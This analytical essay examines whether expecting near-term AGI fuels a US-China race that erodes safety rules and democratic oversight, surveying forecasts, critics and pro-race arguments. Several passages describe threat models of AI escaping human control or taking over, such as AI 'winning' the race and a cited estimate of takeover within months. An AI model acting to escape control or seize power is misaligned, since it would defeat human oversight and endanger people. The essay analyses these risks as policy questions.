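# Does belief in near-term AGI fuel a race that weakens regulation and democratic oversight?

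## What the claim says and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. American companies and officials have spoken of a race to lead in AI, usually against China, since about 2017, and since late 2022 many of them have meant a race to AGI. Critics argue that people who expect AGI within a few years rush to build it before a rival can, and that rushing weakens safety precautions, regulation and public control of the technology.

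A compact version appears in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an article on the AI Now Institute's website: the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine sets nations competing for it, and the competition brings technology firms investment while it weakens the case for regulating them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China and warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four links:

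1. People who run AI companies or governments expect AGI soon, meaning within about five years.
2. Being first therefore looks decisive to them, and being second looks ruinous.
3. Rivals speed up, each because it fears the other will get there first.
4. Speed displaces safety work, regulation and democratic oversight.

Safety work means the testing, research, security measures and delays that make a model less dangerous. Democratic oversight is the power of voters, legislatures, courts and the press to learn of decisions about AI and change them. Each link in the argument is a separate claim, and many people accept one but reject the next.

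### Where the chain can break

People can expect AGI soon without believing that coming second would be ruinous. To believe that, they also need something like the dominance doctrine, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's progress compounds and its gap over everyone else widens. The leader then applies the same systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence until it can easily neutralise its opponents. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it a lasting ability to dominate all rivals.

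The doctrine also assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine accept much the same timetable but reject this assumption, so they see no benefit in coming first. Holders of a "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a military technology that beats all others. They tend to expect slower progress, but even those who foresee nearly complete automation do not think the leader will rule the rest.

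In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea of a decisive lead by pointing to how AI companies have copied one another. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. The two law professors infer that when a leader accelerates, its rivals often speed up too. They concede that recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own successors) might produce a lasting lead, but reply that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the limits. This reply looks weaker than when they wrote it in May 2026, given the November estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research. But a fast-moving leader can still be easy to copy, and the forecasters who publicised those estimates think China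 could probably steal the training recipe.

Someone who believes that the first to reach AGI takes everything must still decide whether racing helps. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects this case, arguing that racing raises the risks to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race. Katja Grace similarly argued in TIME (2023) that one party to a classic arms race can, at least in theory, get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the advanced AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move.

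The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is the clearest real example of people who believe AGI is near but oppose racing to build it. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and concluded that the industry should pause, or at least slow down substantially.

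The EA Forum's entry *AI race* gives the usual reasoning for why racing might reduce safety. A team can plausibly improve its chances by relaxing safety precautions, and the prize is large enough to tempt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this trade in their definition of racing, which involves a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. That is convenient for an argument about whether to race, but it settles by definition something that needs evidence. Under their definition, nobody can race safely, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone is racing. The plainer definition in the list above, speeding up for fear of a rival, leaves the effect on safety open.

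Regulation and oversight can also change independently of what AI companies do internally. A company may shorten its tests without any change in the law, and a legislature may drop a rule even as companies test more. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the undermining of liberal democracy as a separate danger of a US race to superintelligence, alongside great-power war and loss of control over the AI.

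### Race, arms race, competition

Much of the disagreement is about three terms that people in the debate tend to use interchangeably: race, arms race and competition. A race has a finish line and a winner. An arms race is a contest between states for superior armed forces, and it usually has no end point, since each side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more. International relations scholars explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to defend itself, another sees those steps as threats and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. In ordinary competition, several firms can prosper at once, the leader may change from year to year, and governments regulate the product while the firms compete, as they do with medicines and cars.

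Arbel and Tokson think the rivalry over AI is ongoing competition that politicians have mislabelled as a race. In their view, the label helps create a real race, because each country responds with crash investment that looks like hostile intent to the other. The scholarly comment *Against the new space race* objects that comparing AI development to the moon landing makes technology look like a zero-sum game and puts pressure on governments to regulate less. An essay on "AI nationalism" from the AI Now Institute says the phrase "arms race" implies that the winner will dominate every other nation economically, politically and militarily.

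Near-term AGI matters to this dispute because it can give the AI race the finish line it otherwise lacks. If AI is a long series of products, a six-month lead is worth about as much as it is in any other industry. But if AI will cross a threshold in a few years, after which the leader's advantage compounds, the same lead could decide the outcome. People who speak of a race may therefore believe in this threshold, rather than being confused by the metaphor.

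### Believing it and using it

The race argument is that a rule should be dropped or delayed because it would let a rival get ahead. People can make this argument without expecting AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives an early example that concerned existing products. Testifying to the US Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

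The Trump administration is a larger example. Its 2025 AI plan describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, described winning as having the world run on American technology rather than China's, a goal that concerns market share and has no obvious deadline.

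Officials under President Biden came closer to the sincere version. According to Transformer, key members of that administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, and policy circles took up the idea that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. On that basis, the administration tried to slow China down through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Those controls restrict American companies, so in this case belief in a race to AGI led to one kind of regulation. The next administration used the race to argue against other kinds, even though several of its senior people doubted that AGI was near.

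If expecting AGI drove the push to deregulate, the push should weaken among people who stop expecting it, but in the White House after January 2025 it did not. This is a single case, and the Transformer article describing it rests on research co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised race rhetoric since 2017. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. The article repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch, but Altman may still have believed it.

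### From China's 2017 plan to the disputes of 2026

Fear of losing to China is older than the widespread expectation of AGI. In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. By November of that year, two Cambridge researchers had written the first paper in this history to treat talk of a race as a hazard in itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual competitive race. The distinction is still useful, because talk of a race can do harm before any race begins, and companies can also race without talking about it. The dangers the paper names include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. It also considers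 what researchers could do, including describing the development of powerful AI in other ways that might encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at the 2018 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said the United States had to win the AI competition with China. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and people in policy began to discuss AGI, using terms like "short timelines" (AGI would come soon) and "fast takeoffs" (it would come suddenly).

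In widely read essays published in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged democracies to stay ahead of China. That same year, an official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to an AGI capability. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, and six months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

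By 2026 the framing had organised opponents. In June the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published essays against the picture of AI as a zero-sum contest, by contributors including the military historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. Another contributor, Roy Austin of Howard University's law school, sees the arms-race view as a race to the bottom that erodes civil rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The opponents did not persuade the White House, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

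The idea of an AI race already had influence in Washington five years before ChatGPT, so belief in near-term AGI cannot have created it. But the belief may have made the race seem more important and more urgent.

### How near AGI is thought to be

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project publishes the shortest of the prominent forecasts, and it has revised them in both directions. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is the point at which an AGI company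 would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates only slightly earlier.

The forecasts then jumped on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning automated researchers that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives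 before 2028, and only this second milestone clearly amounts to AGI.

The authors published in haste, say the modelling may contain errors, and name the METR report as their largest single source of evidence. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November, so either they were badly surprised or the estimate is too high. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), reviewed the same evidence, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that some people were overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

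The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a much later date. In a survey of April and May 2026, its median date for AGI was 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The institute's own account, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), makes that date conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey sets a high bar for AGI. By Lee's summary, AI must outperform experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone will judge the prediction right or wrong.

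Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, falls in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in early 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, but does not say which definition they used. The article is not careful, as it misdates the median of a well-known 2023 survey by seven years. The definition matters because Metaculus's own list of questions from late July 2026 gave a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

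The wording of the question can change the answer much more than that. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked 1,580 of them in December 2024 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of this happening by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers asked when every *occupation* could be automated put the date at 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. It also thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

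People who expected rapid AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts than those who expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic about speed, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results cover only capabilities over that period, and accuracy there does not show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

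But the claim about a race depends on what the people who set the pace believe, and an expert panel's median is a poor guide to that. Amodei has written that the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and Altman has written that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI (both quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Expectation of near-term AGI is therefore easy to document at the top of two leading companies, but it is patchy in the White House.

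## The case that belief in AGI drives a race and weakens regulation

Critics who make this case agree that expecting AGI weakens public control of AI, but they describe several ways this happens. People who think AGI is inevitable see little point in rules, and those who expect the winner to take everything see any delay as defeat. Lawmakers who worry about future machines may neglect the ones already in use, and a country that is told it is in a race may start competing. The evidence for these mechanisms varies widely, and some could operate even if others did not.

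### Inevitability

In its chapter on AGI mythology, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of AGI makes the technology's current course look inevitable, since "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will". The institute says this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI on their citizens. It adds that under both Biden and Trump, the US government used investment and executive authority to push American companies ahead.

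This reasoning, which the institute attributes to governments rather than endorsing, has a gap. If another company will build AGI anyway, a company gains little by stopping alone. But a law binds every company in the country at once, so the futility of stopping alone is usually a reason to regulate. The inevitability of AGI counts against regulation only when the other builder is beyond the law's reach, which in American debates nearly always means China.

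The AI Now Institute argues that once people accept AGI as a goal, it becomes "the argument to end all other arguments", because it is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate costs of AI on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. A regulator can hardly weigh that benefit against the pollution from a data centre, because nobody has explained how AGI would solve climate change.

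The chapter also describes the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals. Hopes of new military capabilities and fear of Japanese dominance drove the programme. The institute presents the programme as a warning about hype, but it also complicates the case against AGI belief, because a large promise and a feared rival were enough to attract public money before the term AGI was popular.

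### Urgency

Critics find winner-takes-all reasoning in company statements, which weighs a safety rule's benefit against the risk of losing the race. Suppose a rule delays a company by a month. Let B be the rule's benefit, p the amount by which the delay raises the chance of losing the race, and L what the country loses by coming second. The rule is worth having if B is greater than p × L. In an ordinary market, L is modest. Belief in near-term AGI raises L, because the winner would gain lasting dominance, and it also raises p, because a month matters more when AGI is two years away than when it is twenty. By this reasoning, almost no rule that causes such a delay is worth having if L is large enough.

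Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, describe companies making this argument. Chief executives such as Altman predict AGI within a few years and warn of an existential threat to America's global future if China gets there first. Their companies use the same argument to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI says that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". The request for data has little to do with safety and would save the companies money, so the argument can be used to justify almost anything a company wants.

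They think the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing one another and using the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification. But L can also look very large to someone who, like Sacks, wants the world to run on American technology, a goal that doesn't depend on AGI.

The sum also leaves out the danger Grace raised, that the AI itself may win the race, which would give a believer in AGI a reason to slow down. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan describes how companies avoid this conclusion. Each one argues that competitors, whether in China or at Meta, might be less careful, so moving fast is safer than slowing down.

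Some critics suspect that the predicted date for AGI is a tactic. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He thinks the moving date is useful to those who set it because it is near enough to justify huge investment but far enough away to put off accountability.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a theory on much the same observation. Ordinary hype is about a product or a breakthrough and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise in the present and it can keep attracting money. The paper examines statements by AGI's promoters and sorts the uncertainties that keep the promise alive. Some are about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive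 and how it will make money. Others are about its effects on government, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival. Vagueness helps the promoters, because a company that fails to achieve one version of AGI can pursue another. The paper repeats reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set their own benchmark for AGI at $100 billion in profits. It concludes that deep hype displaces democratic oversight, makes regulation look obsolete and presents private companies as the rightful guardians of the technology's future.

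I find the theory more convincing on definitions than on dates.

Its evidence of shifting timelines includes a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Fifteen years later, Metaculus's forecasters still expect "weakly general AI" in 2028, so that date has not shifted. A claim that AGI will arrive within five years is also easier to check than the open-ended promises that define deep hype.

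In the paper's account of politics, Belsunces Gonçalves treats safety proposals, open letters and manifestos against regulation all as ways for technology elites to keep their power. If calls for regulation and attacks on it both support the theory, it is hard to see what a technology executive could say that would count against it. The paper also dates the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause to March, but places it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023.

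### Displacement

O'Sullivan argues that speculation about superintelligence draws attention and money away from the harm that AI already does. Amazon uses handheld devices to direct its warehouse workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Content moderators, mostly in the Global South, view child abuse and sexual violence to train AI systems to filter it. Governments use facial recognition to identify protesters. Legislatures could address these harms now, but reorganising the workplace seems quaint if work is about to disappear, as does regulating surveillance if a superintelligence might soon monitor everyone's thoughts. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle.

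O'Sullivan's legal examples do not quite support his argument. Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but put its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks. The EU's AI Act regulates present harms and also devotes a section to the risks of general models. In each case a government added rules or an institution because of concern about future systems. None shows a government dropping a rule on surveillance or working conditions because attention had moved to AGI. The examples fit equally well with the view that worry about AGI led governments to address more issues.

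O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment, comes closer to showing displacement. He argues that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but have limited attention, resources and political capital. The voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies promised little about the reliability of products already on sale. Altman proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that was likewise "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. Companies give up little by accepting limits on systems they have not built. These examples are good evidence of what the companies preferred, but they do not show that Congress would otherwise have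 passed a privacy law.

Belief in AGI may also change who makes decisions about AI. O'Shaughnessy argued that treating superintelligence as a security threat moves AI policy to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat. The AI Now Institute sees a similar shift in whose expertise counts. Nurses have pressed for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms, but talk of AGI leads people to treat engineers as the experts on medicine and education too. This concern about expertise would hold even if AGI arrived next year, because nurses would still know more than engineers about patient care.

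### Self-fulfilment

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned early on that the rhetoric of a race could itself be dangerous. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that a race makes each power wary of any limit that might bind it more tightly than its rival. The United States rejects a global pause on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, while China endorses general principles but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. In Abiri's reading, the only binding commitment in the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit was to meet again. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Whatever the reasons for these steps, they make later cooperation harder.

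However, if talk of a race makes rivals race, China should have started racing to AGI after years of hearing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's main claim is that China did not appear to be doing so in 2025. The two claims are compatible, since China may respond later, but any evidence that China is not racing is also evidence that American rhetoric has not yet had the effect they fear.

Abiri sees more of a reaction from China, pointing out that its final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft. But the rules kept security assessments and ideological controls, and he acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. In October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Xi Jinping was already telling officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies.

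Money can also make a prediction come true. O'Sullivan writes that as resources flow towards AGI, researchers who might have worked on explainable AI join companies that scale up language models, and the range of possible futures narrows to match the prediction. This plausibly explains how one line of research crowds out others, but it fits poorly with the view that AGI is a fiction, since money cannot make an unworkable method succeed.

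### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether deregulation serves national security, leaving aside whether "arms race" is a fair metaphor and whether cooperation would be better. He attacks a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through near-term oversight would, so states should defer or dilute rules until they have an unassailable lead. His argument concerns the race with China in general, and AGI is only the most distant of the dangers he considers. If his argument works, it is also a reply to officials who want to win the race but don't expect AGI.

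The argument for deregulating to win the AGI race depends on three assumptions, so refuting any one of them would defeat it. The first is that a temporary speedup from deregulation would produce a lasting lead. The second is that rules slow developers enough to matter. The third is that reaching the frontier first would add more security than hasty deployment would take away.

Abiri argues that no country can keep a lasting lead in AI because methods spread too quickly. He cites figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Matching GPT-3's performance cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Developers openly released roughly two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023. Meta's LLaMA model leaked, intruders stole details of OpenAI's internal work, and researchers who change jobs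 take know-how that confidentiality agreements don't cover. A country that sacrifices safety for speed therefore accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

Abiri allows that the trade might still be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. This exception is large because the dominance doctrine predicts just such benefits, and the speed at which ordinary models spread does not settle whether the doctrine is right. His argument is therefore stronger against officials who want market dominance than against those who expect a threshold at which a short lead becomes decisive.

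He tests whether racing brings security over three time horizons, taken from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, the dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks, and deregulation removes disclosure duties, liability and checks on where content came from. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and deregulation threatens safeguards such as risk tests for models and screening of synthetic DNA orders. In the long term, countries racing to AGI would deploy systems they cannot control. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation" because each country's racing leaves all of them exposed.

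Abiri's own evidence on how quickly AI spreads somewhat complicates his argument. If dangerous capabilities reach everyone within months, American rules for American models cannot keep them from someone who uses a foreign or leaked model. The rules could still help, since a slower leader may slow the followers who copy it, and DNA screening can catch an attacker whichever model he used. But the largest gains in security would need agreements between states, which Abiri says the race makes very hard to reach.

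### Whether regulation slows innovation

The remaining assumption is that rules slow developers down. Abiri confusingly labels it "low drag", though it means that regulation creates a lot of drag. He replies that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and he calls environmental law perhaps the strongest evidence. The relevant idea is the Porter hypothesis, that good environmental standards prompt innovations worth more than the cost of compliance. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirming that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", and he credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with producing Tesla.

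The evidence he cites is weaker than that wording suggests. His footnote describes the meta-analysis as finding that strict but *flexible* regulation *typically* raises productivity. Another review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. Small effects are enough for his argument, which only requires that rules do little harm to competitiveness. But regulation can shift innovation towards cleaner technologies without increasing innovation overall. By analogy, mandatory safety tests would push AI companies towards safer models but would not necessarily produce more powerful models sooner, which is what someone trying to win a race cares about.

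The California mandate is an even weaker comparison. It required carmakers to sell a new kind of car, which helped create a market for the companies that made such cars, but a rule that requires testing before release brings an AI company no new customers. Carmakers also had years to adapt, whereas the timescale in the doctrine Abiri attacks is months.

Much of his evidence from other fields compares one kind of regulation with another. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40% compared with the normal procedure, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been stronger to begin with. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a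 good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. Even the improved drug review takes longer than the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

There is little evidence about AI itself. IBM reports that data-provenance standards cut the time it needs to clear third-party data by 58%, but it is assessing its own governance programme. In one survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI. Abiri also cites a game-theoretic model in which minimal regulation never maximises consumer welfare and strict regulation becomes optimal when foreign competition is high. This result is useful for judging the effects on consumers, but it does not measure speed.

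China provides a more direct test, and it partly counts against Abiri. To show that Chinese developers are regulated, he cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed". Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot for about six months while they completed its security assessment. Abiri later argues that oversight need not halt deployment, saying that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Both statements may be true of different periods, which would suggest that a new AI rule can cause a serious delay at first but that the delay shrinks as regulators and companies learn the procedure.

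Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the financial crisis, raised banking costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. His stronger evidence comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to its digital regulation. The evidence as a whole supports the modest claim that well-designed rules need not cause much delay. That answers an official who says that any safety rule would hand the lead to China, but not someone who thinks a few weeks could decide everything. The reply to that person depends on whether winning a careless race would make anyone safer.

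### Myth or danger

These critics often oppose the same companies, but they disagree about whether AGI is coming. The AI Now Institute describes AGI as a mythology that hides how shallow today's models are. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls it too ill-defined to be a practical research agenda, and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* likens predictions such as Altman's "the takeoff has started" to religious beliefs about the end of the world. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, oppose a race to superintelligence because they take the danger of losing control seriously. The AI Futures Project also opposes a race, because it expects superhuman AI researchers next year.

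The sceptics rely heavily on a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Policy Press highlights the 77% who would rather prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly, but that preference doesn't show when they expect AGI. The poll also predates most of the progress that, in Todd's review, experts underestimated. O'Shaughnessy's 2023 argument has a similar problem, because he took a delay in training OpenAI's next model as a sign that progress would need new technical breakthroughs. The complaint that AGI is badly defined is still valid, but the claim that it is remote is weaker than when these critics made it.

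The AI Now Institute says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the AI industry. It argues that their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep those systems from China. People who fear AGI can reply that calling it a myth leaves governments unprepared.

People who expect AGI soon would write different laws from people who doubt it. O'Shaughnessy warned that requiring a licence to train advanced models would burden small companies and open-source developers for the sake of a speculative threat. To someone who expects AGI in two years, control over training may be the most important rule of all. The argument that concern about AGI draws attention away from other problems is strongest if AGI is distant, since attention to a real and imminent danger is hardly a distraction. The argument that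 urgency weakens regulation applies whether or not AGI is near, because a government that wrongly believes in a deadline can drop a rule just as quickly as one that is right.

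## The case that the race is real and must be won

The most careful advocates of racing accept that a rushed AGI could be dangerous, but they think losing would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian government with that advantage would be worse than the added risk of moving fast.
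4. If the United States paused, nothing would make China pause too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In the series, he calls AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes. That is close to the date the AI Futures Project now expects, but more than twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicts.

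### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner holds a strong version of the dominance doctrine. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of twenty to thirty years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. If research runs ten times faster, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence is equal to twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress. By the same arithmetic, however, a lead of two months is equal to less than two years, which would not leave an opposing army helpless. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of a few months might be decisive. For that to be true, systems would have to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman within those months and have an immediate use, such as hacking that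 shuts down an opponent's forces.

He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner wrote that China was behind but could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He wrote that China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence for the prediction is mixed. Arbel and Tokson describe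 a campaign in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies were using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is large-scale copying, but it does not require stealing the secrets behind the original model.

The third premise depends on what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Dictatorships have fallen to coups and uprisings partly because rulers need soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Aschenbrenner expects AI-controlled forces to remove that weakness, so a regime that developed superintelligence first might last indefinitely. He allows that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone but does not want to rely on that.

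He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". Governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each then has reason to break the treaty and to expect the others to break it first.

Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation because neither side can stop to check its systems without risking falling behind. He therefore wants the United States to race to get far enough ahead that it can slow down. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months during the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) to make sure its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it could not.

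### Executives and officials

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Katzke and Futerman quote his phrase for the result he hopes for, an "eternal 1991", which recalls the West's position as the Soviet Union collapsed. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

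A month after the entente essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI, which was its top recommendation to Congress according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Few other official texts name AGI so explicitly. Katzke and Futerman judged at the time that most of Washington wanted to preserve a general technological advantage over China, a goal that does not require a race to superintelligence.

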